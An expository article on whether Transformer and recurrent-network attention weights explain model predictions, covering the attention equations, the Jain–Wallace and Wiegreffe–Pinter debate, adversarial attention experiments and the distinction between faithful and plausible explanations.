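# Attention weights as explanations of Transformer predictions

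## What a Transformer layer computes and what an explanation must show

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, in every layer, how much each position should draw on the others. These amounts, called attention weights, are never negative and sum to one over the positions a given position can draw on. Colouring each word by its weight produces a heatmap, or attention map, in which a few words stand out. Researchers have long used such maps to explain why a model gave a particular answer, but since 2019 others have disputed that the maps explain this. The dispute is partly experimental and partly about what "explain" means, and both parts are hard to follow without knowing how the model uses the weights.

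### Where the heatmap comes from

Attention weights go back to machine translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) built an English-to-French translator from recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and update a vector of numbers, the hidden state, at each step. Earlier translators of this type encoded the whole English sentence in a single fixed-length vector, and their output got worse as sentences got longer. Bahdanau and colleagues instead kept one vector per English word. For each French word, the model scored every English position, converted the scores into weights that sum to one, and passed the weighted sum of the vectors to the network that produces the French.

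They then printed the weights as a grid, with the English words along one side, the French words along the other, and brighter squares for higher weights. Most of the bright squares lie along the diagonal, because the two languages mostly keep the same word order. They leave the diagonal where the order differs. In "European Economic Area", the weight for the French "zone" falls on "Area", two words further on, and the weights for the next French words fall on "Economic" and then "European". For the "l'" of "l'homme", the model put weight on both "the" and "man", which is sensible because the French article depends on the noun. They wrote that the grid shows "which positions in the source sentence were considered more important" for each French word.

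They describe a network that processed the English text in both directions, so the vector at each position summarised the words before and after it, with an emphasis on the nearby ones. The weight on "Area" is therefore a weight on the vector stored at "Area", and the grid does not show how much of that vector comes from the word itself.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the Transformer, which keeps attention but drops recurrent networks. The paper suggested that, as a side benefit, attention "could yield more interpretable models", and it included attention maps in which some parts of the model seemed to follow the syntax of the sentence. For text classifiers, such maps usually show the text itself, with words coloured by their attention weights. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gives the example of a film review that a model scored as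 negative. The word "waste", in "what a waste of time", has a high weight, and a reader might conclude that this word is largely why the model gave the review that score.

### One layer, step by step

For a text of $n$ tokens, the model first looks up a learned vector for each token, and the original Transformer adds a vector that encodes the token's position. The resulting $n$ vectors are the first hidden states. Each layer takes in $n$ hidden states $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each a row of $d$ numbers (512 in the original Transformer), and returns $n$ new ones. The equations below follow *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021), which writes the attention step so that each position's contribution stays separate.

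Attention happens in several heads, which run in parallel and have their own learned matrices. To update position $i$, a head computes a query from $x_i$ and a key from every $x_j$, and multiplies them to get a score:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K + b_K, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i k_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of components in each query and key vector, 64 in the original model. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ is meant to help training. If the components of two vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_h$, so vectors with more components tend to produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are extremely small.

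That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In a model that writes text from left to right, the head first sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in blanked-out words, has no such mask, so each position can draw on the whole text.

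So far the head has settled only the proportions. What it passes on comes from a different matrix. Each hidden state yields a value vector $x_j W_V + b_V$, the head adds up the value vectors in proportion to their weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ maps the sum from 64 numbers back to 512. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term first, so one can push both matrices into a single function:

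$$f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V)\, W_O, \qquad \text{output of the head at } i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

The vector $f(x_j)$ is the transformed value vector. It is what the head would add at position $i$ if the weight on position $j$ were one. The model then adds the heads together. With $h$ as the number of the head and $X$ for all the hidden states at once,

$$\mathrm{Attn}_i(X) = \sum_{h} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}^{(h)} f^{(h)}(x_j)$$

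Vaswani and colleagues describe this last step as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. The calculation is the same, because the large matrix is the heads' output matrices stacked on top of each other.

The encoder of the original Transformer, which processes the input sentence, has six layers with eight heads each, so it produces 48 attention maps per sentence. For a sentence of 20 tokens, each map has 20 rows of weights, and each row is a separate distribution, for a total of 960. A published heatmap usually shows one map, one row, or an average over several heads.

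Three more operations complete the layer. The residual connection adds the old hidden state to the result of the attention step, giving $x_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i(X)$. Layer normalisation takes a vector $y$, subtracts the mean $m(y)$ of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $s(y)$, and then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts $\gamma$ and $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \frac{y - m(y)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

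The feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position by itself. In the original model it expands the 512 numbers to 2048, sets the negative ones to zero, and shrinks the result back to 512:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The feed-forward block has its own residual connection and normalisation, and none of the three moves information between positions. Only attention does that, which is a large part of why people look to attention weights for an explanation, although the parts around attention change how much effect the weights have.

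Where the normalisation sits depends on the model. The original Transformer and BERT normalise after the addition:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}\big(x_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i(X)\big)$$

Most current language models normalise the input of the attention step and leave the sum alone:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i\big(\mathrm{LN}(X)\big)$$

*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) lists GPT-3 and PaLM as examples and gives more stable training of very deep networks as a reason for the change. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) treats the older placement of layer normalisation as one that modern Transformers have replaced. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer arrangement in the open models Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalise both the input and the output of the block before adding the output to the old hidden state.

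The position of the normalisation affects how to measure what attention contributes. In BERT, the normalisation rescales the old hidden state and the attention result together. In a model such as Llama 3, which normalises before the block, the old hidden state passes through the addition unscaled, and the value matrix acts on a normalised copy of each $x_j$. A formula derived for BERT therefore has to be rewritten for models like Llama 3.

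### The classifier in the first experiments

The experiments that started the dispute used a simpler model. Jain and Wallace worked mostly with a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory, a common kind of recurrent network) and put a single attention layer on top of it. The recurrent network runs over the text in both directions and produces a hidden state $h_t$ for each of the $T$ tokens. A scoring function $\phi$ compares each hidden state with a query vector $Q$, which in question answering, for instance, encodes the question. The rest is short:

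$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\phi(h, Q)\big), \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

The model feeds the weighted sum of the hidden states to one output layer, with parameters $\theta$ and output function $\sigma$, which yields the prediction $\hat{y}$. The tasks included telling positive film reviews from negative ones, recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, and answering questions about news articles. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) used the same architecture and a subset of the tasks in their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*.

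| | Recurrent classifier with attention | Encoder of the original Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention distributions for a text of 20 tokens | 1 | 960 |
| What the weight multiplies | the hidden state itself | the hidden state after the value and output matrices |
| What comes after the weighted sum | one output layer | residual connection, normalisation, feed-forward block, further layers |
| How other words get into a hidden state | through the recurrent network, before attention | through attention in earlier layers |

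The recurrent classifier has only one set of attention weights, and everything the output layer receives has gone through it, which makes this the most favourable case for reading the heatmap as an explanation. But the heatmap is still hard to interpret, because each hidden state already carries information from the whole text by the time the model applies the weights. *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2020) illustrates this with invented proportions, in which the vector at the word "movie" comes only 80 per cent from "movie" and 20 per cent from "the" and "good". A high weight on that vector would then be a misleading sign that only "movie" was important. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also ran a version without the recurrent network, in which each $h_t$ depends only on its own token.

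Transformers have the same problem from the second layer on. Each hidden state entering the first layer represents a single token, but later hidden states also contain information that attention has added from other positions. An attention map from the tenth layer therefore connects positions whose contents may differ greatly from the words that label them.

Recurrent models and Transformers differ enough that a result from one does not carry over to the other without further work, and for some years most of the evidence came from recurrent models. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) could still point to only a few works that had analysed attention as explanation in models with several heads in their survey of the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?*

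### Four things "explains" can mean

The dispute is mostly about explanations of single predictions. Bibal and colleagues distinguish these local explanations from global ones, which describe how a model behaves in general. A global finding, such as that a certain head tends to connect verbs with their objects, may be true and useful, but it doesn't explain why the model classified a particular review as negative.

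Even for a single prediction, "attention explains the output" can stand for at least four different statements:

1. The weight sets a position's share in the sum that one head computes.
2. A position with a high weight mattered to the output of the layer.
3. The input token at that position mattered to the prediction.
4. The weights show why the model decided as it did.

The statement about one head's sum is true by definition, since the head computes $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$. It is also a limited statement, because a position's share of the weights can differ from its share of the result. A position with a weight of 0.6 adds 0.6 times its transformed value vector, which may be short or long.

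Whether a position matters to a layer's output depends on more than its attention weight. It also depends on the vector that the weight multiplies, what the other heads add at the same place, and how large all of this is compared with the old hidden state that comes in through the residual connection. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that researchers analyzing attention typically assume that the weight represents one position's contribution to the new vector at another. One can check this assumption inside a single layer, without looking at the final prediction.

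Most people read an attention heatmap as showing which words led to the prediction. Jain and Wallace describe this as the assumption that highly weighted inputs "are responsible for model outputs", and Wiegreffe and Pinter, who disagree with them on much else, also take the central question to be whether high weights on some parts of the input lead the model to its prediction. A layer's output alone can't establish this, because the hidden state at a position is not the token at that position, as explained above, and later layers may make little use of that output. The natural test is to remove the word and see whether the prediction changes.

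Even if the words with high attention weights are the important ones, listing them does not explain why the model made its prediction. An explanation would also have to show what the model did with those words. Attention weights cannot be negative, so by themselves they do not distinguish a word that pushed the model towards the label "negative" from one that pushed against it. If "not" and "good" both get high weights, the weights do not show whether the model combined them into "not good" or used each separately.

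People can agree on one of these statements while thinking they are arguing about another. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention as a form of partial transparency because it gives a readable weighting of hidden states. Their claim is close to the statement about one head's sum and is compatible with everything Jain and Wallace found.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The purpose of an explanation is also ambiguous. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the model's prediction is wrong.

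Wiegreffe and Pinter's 2020 article illustrates the difference between plausible and faithful explanations with a system that forecasts rain. The system could explain its forecast by citing cloud formations and atmospheric pressure, or by saying that the god of thunder is angry. If the forecast was actually based on a belief about the god, the explanation about clouds would be plausible but unfaithful, because listeners would readily accept it even though it misreports how the system made the forecast. The absurd explanation would be more useful to engineers who need to fix the system.

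Some systems are trained directly to give plausible explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes models with an extra component that learns from human-written justifications to write one for each decision. This training makes the component's text sound more like a person giving reasons, but it does not tie the text to the computation that produced the decision.

The danger is less obvious with heatmaps, because they correctly report weights from inside the model. But the way people interpret a heatmap may be unfaithful, for instance if they conclude that the model classified the review as negative because of "waste". This interpretation is convincing because a human reader would also have picked "waste", but that agreement is evidence about the review and human readers, and only weak evidence about what the prediction depended on.

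How much faithfulness matters depends on how the explanation is used. If the purpose is to make a system pleasant to work with, plausibility may be enough. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue in their 2019 paper that the proper test is then to ask people, which Jain and Wallace did not do. But when a system recommends whether to release a prisoner on bail, an explanation that points to respectable reasons while the model relies on words that indicate race would hide what the judge needs to know. Luo, Ivison and colleagues suggest in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining single predictions, that an unfaithful explanation that users trust could be the worst case.

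Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words are important, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both expectations on the recurrent classifier.

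## Whether different attention weights lead to a different prediction

Jain and Wallace tested their two expectations about attention weights on a dozen tasks. They and the researchers who replied to them mostly used recurrent classifiers with one attention layer, plus a few simpler networks for comparison. None of the models in this section is a Transformer.

Seven of the tasks have two labels. The model classifies single sentences (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST) and whole film reviews (IMDB) by sentiment, news articles as world or business (AG News), newsgroup posts as baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups), and tweets by whether they mention a drug's side effects. The other two of the seven use hospital discharge summaries, which the model classifies by whether the patient has diabetes in one task and by type of anaemia in the other. Four more tasks are question answering, one on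 CNN news articles and three on short artificial stories (bAbI). In the last task, SNLI, the model predicts whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. An SST sentence has 19 tokens on average, an IMDB review 179 and a diabetes summary 1,858, so the weights can vary in far more ways in some tasks than in others.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

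Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two other scores for each word. One is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the input at that word changes slightly. They kept the attention weights fixed while calculating it, so the gradient shows how much the word affects the output at the weight that the heatmap displays. The other score comes from leaving the word out, which is the simplest kind of erasure test. They deleted the word, ran the model again and recorded how far the output moved, using the total variation distance between the two sets of class probabilities:

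$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} \left|\hat{y}_{1c} - \hat{y}_{2c}\right|$$

With two classes, the distance is how much the probability of either class changes. If the probability of "negative" drops from 0.90 to 0.85, the distance is 0.05.

To compare two scores over a text of $n$ words, they used Kendall's tau, which looks only at the order in which each score ranks the words. Take every pair of words, let $C$ be the number of pairs that both scores put in the same order, and let $D$ be the number that they put in opposite orders:

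$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings, and −1 for reversed rankings. Without ties, a tau of 0.37 means that the two rankings put a little over two thirds of the pairs in the same order, compared with about half for unrelated rankings.

The table gives the average correlations for some of the tasks. Where there are two figures, each belongs to one of the two classes.

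| Task | Recurrent model, attention and gradient | Recurrent model, attention and leaving words out | Averaging model, attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| AG News | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| Diabetes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

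The averaging model in the last column has attention but no recurrent network. Its weights agree with the gradient much better, most of all on 20 Newsgroups. This suggests that the low correlations come from the recurrent network, which mixes the words before attention weighs them, rather than from attention itself. Jain and Wallace suspect the same.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither the gradient nor leaving words out shows for certain which words a model used, and that how high the correlation should be is subjective. But the two measures agree with each other better than either agrees with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average, except on SNLI. Tau could also be low because a long text contains many unimportant words whose order is close to random, even if the scores agreed on the few important words. Such noise should also have lowered the correlation between the gradient and leaving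 words out, and the correlations in the averaging model, but it did not lower them as much. Jain and Wallace still leave open the possibility that attention agrees with the other measures about the top few words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter call this part of the work convincing, though in an earlier blog post they had questioned the use of rank correlation and criticized the lack of baselines. Jain and Wallace revised their paper after the post appeared. Wiegreffe and Pinter's published reply is about the other half of the experiments, which change the attention weights but keep the words the same.

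### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

The simplest way to change the weights is to shuffle them. For each text, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed, randomly shuffled the weights among positions 100 times, and took the median change in the output. For the film review whose heatmap highlights "waste", the median change was 0.006. Across the tasks, they found many texts in which one word had a large weight but shuffling made little difference to the output.

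They then searched for the most different weights that would still give the same answer, which they call adversarial attention. This needs a measure of how different two sets of weights are, and they chose the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares each set with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}\left(\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}\left(\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}\right), \qquad \bar{\alpha} = \frac{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2}{2}$$

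Here $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \ln (p_t/q_t)$ is a standard measure of how far the distribution $p$ departs from $q$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical. Its maximum is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for text of any length, and it reaches this when no position has weight in both sets.

For each text, an optimiser looked for several sets of weights that were as far as possible from the original set and from each other, while the output stayed within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the original output:

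$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

(The formula shows the case of a single alternative.) They set $\epsilon$ to 0.01 for classification and to 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers and small changes add up. For many texts, the search got close to the ceiling. It worked slightly less well when the original weights were concentrated on one word. For the review with "waste", it found weights that highlight "was" instead, and the score stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the score, so pointing to "waste" is misleading.

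The diabetes task was an exception. When the model had recognised diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found no very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace think that a few words in these summaries are near-certain signs of the disease, so the prediction changes sharply when those words lose their weight. For patients without diabetes, the weights could again be changed with little effect on the output. The exception shows that attention can pass the test, and suggests that it will pass when the evidence sits at a few positions and nowhere else.

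### What the replacement weights are evidence of

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that attention weights depend on the rest of the model. A trained scoring function computes them from the hidden states, and the output layer learned its parameters alongside that function. Jain and Wallace overwrote the computed weights one text at a time, without checking whether any trained model would produce the replacements. They therefore found adversarial weights for individual texts, but not a trained model that produces such weights. Jain and Wallace had partly conceded this in their paper, noting that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the attention layer itself.

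The objection limits what the search can show about how models behave after training, but it is weaker against the search as a test of cause and effect. If someone claims that the output is 0.01 because the weight lies on "waste", the natural check is to move the weight and keep everything else fixed. Jain and Wiegreffe (2023), who had been on opposite sides of the dispute, looked back on it in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*. In their slides, Jain responds to this objection by agreeing that the attention mechanism as a whole is the proper thing to study, and asking why people then publish heatmaps of a handful of examples.

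Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention provides *an* explanation and need not provide the only one. A two-way classifier combines 179 weighted hidden states into one number for an average IMDB review, so it is no surprise that many combinations give the same number. Some of Jain and Wallace's examples fit this argument well. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that in the question-answering examples, the adversarial weights fall on another occurrence of the right word. In one bAbI story, for instance, John and Sandra both travel to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. Moving attention from one "garden" to the other hardly gives a competing explanation of the answer "garden".

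The case of "was" is harder to defend in this way, because nobody would offer "was" as a second good reason for calling a review negative. Jain accepted that a prediction can have several valid causes and asked whether attention shows which of them the model used. Wiegreffe and Pinter partly agree. They say that alternatives don't count against an explanation that only has to be plausible, but when it has to be faithful, they consider the demand for uniqueness well defined and the idea of searching for alternatives valuable, so they built their own version of the search.

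Grimsley et al. (2020) go further than either side. Drawing on the philosophy of science, they assert that attention layers over text cannot give causal explanations at all, though they allow for non-causal explanations. The shuffling experiments alone do not support such a general claim, since shuffling the weights did change the prediction on the diabetes task.

### Whether the task needs attention

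Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether learned attention weights improved the classifier's performance. They retrained the recurrent classifier with the same fixed weight at every position and compared F1 scores. F1 combines the share of the model's positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Uniform weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on anaemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. The drops were smaller on the two news tasks, from 0.964 to only 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. Wiegreffe and Pinter set both aside, commenting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept SST, where F1 fell from 0.831 to 0.822, as a borderline case.

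This excludes 20 Newsgroups, with its very low correlations, from the evidence against attention. The correction is fair, but it does little to help someone reading a heatmap. A classifier that doesn't need attention still produces a map with a few bright words, and the reader can't tell from the map that the attention was unnecessary.

The effect of replacing learned weights with uniform ones also depends on whether this is done throughout or only at test time. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) tested both. On IMDB, a recurrent classifier with uniform weights throughout was 0.8 percentage points less accurate than the normal one. When they trained the classifier normally and made the weights uniform only at test time, it lost 6.3 points. So the trained network depends on its learned weights to some extent, although another network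 can learn to do almost as well without them.

The same changes did far more damage in tasks with two texts. On SNLI, using uniform weights throughout training and testing cut accuracy by 41.8 points from 75.7 per cent, and shuffling the learned weights cut it by 41.0. On the CNN questions, shuffling cut accuracy by 54.8 points from 63.4 per cent. Recurrent translation models also got much worse. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that the negative findings hold for single-text classification but do not generalise. They argue that in a single-text classifier, the weight on a hidden state is computed from that state and some fixed parameters, so attention works like a gate, which scales its input up or down. In the other tasks, the weight also depends on a second text or on what the model has translated so far.

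However, the model's design explains the size of the SNLI drop more simply. The classifier receives only the weighted sum over the first sentence, and the second sentence affects the result only through the weights. Fixing the weights therefore hides the second sentence from the classifier, and accuracy falls to about 34 per cent, roughly what guessing among three labels would achieve. The drop proves that the weights carry indispensable information, but not that a reader can see in a heatmap which words decided the answer. Jain and Wallace's search did find very different weights for single SNLI examples that left the output almost unchanged. Calling attention a gate doesn't settle the matter for single texts either, since a gate that shut out every word but one would be quite informative.

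### Retraining the model with different weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same classifier eight times from different random starting values to see how different two attention maps have to be before the difference means anything. On SST, the attention weights were surprisingly similar across runs. For patients without diabetes, they varied a good deal, which makes the large divergences that Jain and Wallace had found there seem less remarkable.

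That baseline can support either side. If retraining the model produces a different heatmap but similar predictions, the adversarial weights are not unusual, but the original heatmap is also not a reliable explanation of the model's prediction. Jain and Wiegreffe acknowledge the second interpretation in their joint talk.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained an adversary, a complete model that produces its own weights for every text. Starting from a normally trained model $b$, they trained a new model $a$ to give the same outputs with different attention, by minimising

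$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

over the training set. A larger $\lambda$ rewards the model more for moving its weights away from the original ones. Since one set of parameters has to work for every text, the adversary has much less freedom than a search that treats each text separately. For a short review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's method put all the weight on one arbitrary word. The trained adversary still gave several words more than 0.1 each.

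On some tasks, the adversary could still move far from the original attention weights with little loss in F1. On IMDB, its F1 was 0.906 at an average divergence of 0.405, as good as the normal model's. It was 0.905 at a divergence of 0.615 and 0.888 at 0.691, where the two sets of weights hardly overlap. On diabetes, the adversary maintained its F1 of 0.775 at a divergence of 0.409, but fell to 0.690 at 0.646 and to 0.645 at the maximum divergence, below the score of the model with uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They add that the search over single texts exaggerated how easy it is, because it reached greater divergences with smaller changes in the output.

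Tutek and Šnajder (2020) repeated the experiment in *Staying True to Your Word* and came to distrust it for two reasons. First, the adversary has to copy the original model's outputs, including its mistakes, and a model that makes the same mistakes will probably rely on the same patterns and attend to similar words. The search may therefore miss adversaries that classify equally well using other patterns, so a failed search is weak evidence that attention explains the prediction. Second, a successful search is hard to interpret, because without knowing which words are good reasons for a prediction, one cannot tell whether a high divergence means that the adversary attends to irrelevant words or to other relevant ones. They also cite work showing that people can train a model so that its attention weights hide features it uses.

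### Learned weights as guides for a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran another test that helps with the second of these problems. They built a network that processes each word without access to its neighbours, and gave it a fixed set of weights for combining the words of each text. If the words with high weights are informative on their own, the network should do well. The table gives its F1 scores with weights from four sources.

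| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-by-word model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Normally trained recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the word-by-word model performed better with weights from the normal recurrent model than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention weights are not arbitrary and capture something about word importance that holds outside the model that produced them. This is good evidence that attention weights are not noise. However, the recurrent network read the whole text before it set the weights, so they may carry some information from the context as well as indicate which words are useful.

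The adversary's weights did much worse than the original weights, except on anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this exception to the skewed data and to the adversary's weights having stayed closer to the originals. On SST and IMDB, the adversary's weights did even worse than uniform weights, so it is unlikely that the adversary had simply found other good words to attend to. Wiegreffe and Pinter take the result as support for normal attention, since the alternatives are less useful.

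The adversary that supplied the IMDB weights had an F1 of 0.905, so it classified reviews as well as the normal model. Yet its weights lay on words that led a classifier that processes each word separately to wrong predictions. Its heatmaps would give a false idea of what in the reviews had led to its own predictions, and its accuracy would not reveal this. The guide test can expose such a model, but passing the test doesn't show that a model relied on the highlighted words, because the test measures whether those words predict the label and not how the recurrent model used them.

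### Why moving the weights often changes so little

Both positions rest mainly on experiments, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out, and the experiments do not say why a classifier should be so indifferent to its own attention. Tutek and Šnajder give a reason that takes one line of algebra. The output layer multiplies the weighted sum of hidden states by a matrix $W$ and adds a constant $b$. Because the weights sum to one, this is the same as applying the output layer to each hidden state first and averaging afterwards:

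$$W\Big(\sum_{t} \alpha_t h_t\Big) + b = \sum_{t} \alpha_t\, p_t, \qquad p_t = W h_t + b$$

The number $p_t$ is the score that the text would get if all the weight were on position $t$. The real score is a weighted average of these numbers, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. If they are all nearly equal, no choice of weights can move the score by much. (Some sets of weights even produce exactly the same sum, but near-equality is enough here.)

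Tutek and Šnajder plotted the probability predicted from each position in an SST sentence and found that most positions on their own gave nearly the same prediction as the whole sentence. Averaged over the test data, this per-position probability was 0.712 on SST and 0.887 on AG News, where 0.5 means that a position favors neither class. The recurrent network has already spread the information behind the prediction over much of the text before attention is applied.

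This explains most of what Jain and Wallace found. The recurrent network has probably carried information from "waste" and the words around it to the hidden state at "was", so that state also gives a negative score, and the search can move the weight there without changing the prediction. In the diabetes summaries, the decisive information seems to stay at a few positions, so changing the weights changes the prediction.

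Because a hidden state can carry information from other words, attention on "was" and attention on "waste" need not be two competing reasons for the score. Both hidden states may contain the same conclusion. Wiegreffe and Pinter are therefore right that finding other weights does not refute the original ones as a description of which hidden states the model combined. But Jain and Wallace's objection holds for the heatmap, which labels each hidden state with a word that may have contributed little to it.

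If the spreading of information is the problem, keeping each hidden state closer to its own word should help. Tutek and Šnajder tried this in several ways, including a training penalty on the distance between a hidden state and its word's vector, and an extra task of filling in blanked-out words. With the penalty, and with the same kind of attention layer that Jain and Wallace reported on, the average F1 on SST hardly changed (83.5 per cent, against 84.2 without it), but shuffling the attention weights lowered it by 18.0 points instead of 5.0. On IMDB, the drop from shuffling rose from 13.4 to 43.3 points, while F1 in normal use fell by 1.2 points. Attaching the word's vector to the hidden state made little difference on SST or IMDB, perhaps because the classifier can ignore the attached part.

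Shuffling the attention weights lowered the ordinary model's IMDB score by 13.4 points, more than the small median changes in Jain and Wallace's examples would suggest. An ordinary classifier's weights can matter on a fair number of texts even when they make no difference on many others.

Tutek and Šnajder think the new sensitivity supports reading the weights as explanations, because fewer alternative sets of weights now give the same prediction. They do not claim that it makes the weights faithful. Their definition of faithful attention is also open to question, because it depends on whether the weight falls on words that a human reader would consider relevant, which is closer to plausibility. A model that used a spurious cue would fail this test even if its attention accurately showed that it used the cue.

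### Attention and the information in hidden states

Given this spreading of information, a narrower question is whether the weights pick out the hidden states, rather than the words, that matter most to the output. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) studied this in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. They grouped hidden states by attention rank, so that the first group held the state with the highest weight from every test text, the second group held the state with the second-highest weight, and so on. They then estimated how much information each group carried about the model's output, and used a weighted form of Kendall's tau to check whether groups with higher attention carried more.

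For a recurrent network with the additive scoring function that Jain and Wallace mainly reported on, the average correlation was 0.92. The correlation did not fall when Wen and colleagues froze the hidden states and retrained the attention layer from scratch, but it fell on every task when they froze the attention weights and retrained everything else. They take this to show that the attention layer learns to find the informative hidden states. The correlation also depended heavily on the scoring function. Averaged over recurrent, convolutional and word-by-word encoders, it was 0.80 with additive scoring but only 0.45 with scaled dot-product scoring, the kind that Transformers use. The classification tasks had no query to compare with, so the dot-product version there was a simple learned score for each hidden state. The weights were also less informative when they were similar in size.

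These results support only the claim that high weights tend to fall on hidden states from which one can read the output. Wen and colleagues state that their analysis connects the output to the hidden states but does not show how those states relate to the words. The analysis also averages over a whole test set, so it describes a tendency of the model rather than the reason for any one prediction.

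When Wen and colleagues tested Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary, training a model to use different weights lowered the correlation by only 0.02 to 0.09. They see this as a sign that attention is robust. On AG News, however, the adversary's weights had a divergence of 0.664 from the original ones, close to the maximum, and the correlation fell by just 0.05. Both models passed the test, with very similar outputs but almost entirely different heatmaps. The test therefore gives no grounds for preferring one heatmap to the other as an account of which words led to the prediction.

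### From one attention layer to many

Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote in 2020 that nobody could say with certainty what attention weights reveal about models in general, and they encouraged researchers to test each task and model separately. In the joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that both of their search methods had found adversarial weights, with varying success, and that attention in recurrent LSTM networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions. They also agreed that faithfulness is hard to evaluate because no right answer is known, so researchers have to justify their criteria.

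All of this concerns a model with one attention layer, one head and one query per text. Jain and Wiegreffe contrasted this with the 13-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA, which has 40 layers of 40 heads and so produces about 160,000 separate sets of weights for an input of 100 tokens. A common shortcut for BERT is to look only at the last layer and combine all its heads' weights for one special token, whose final vector the classifier uses.

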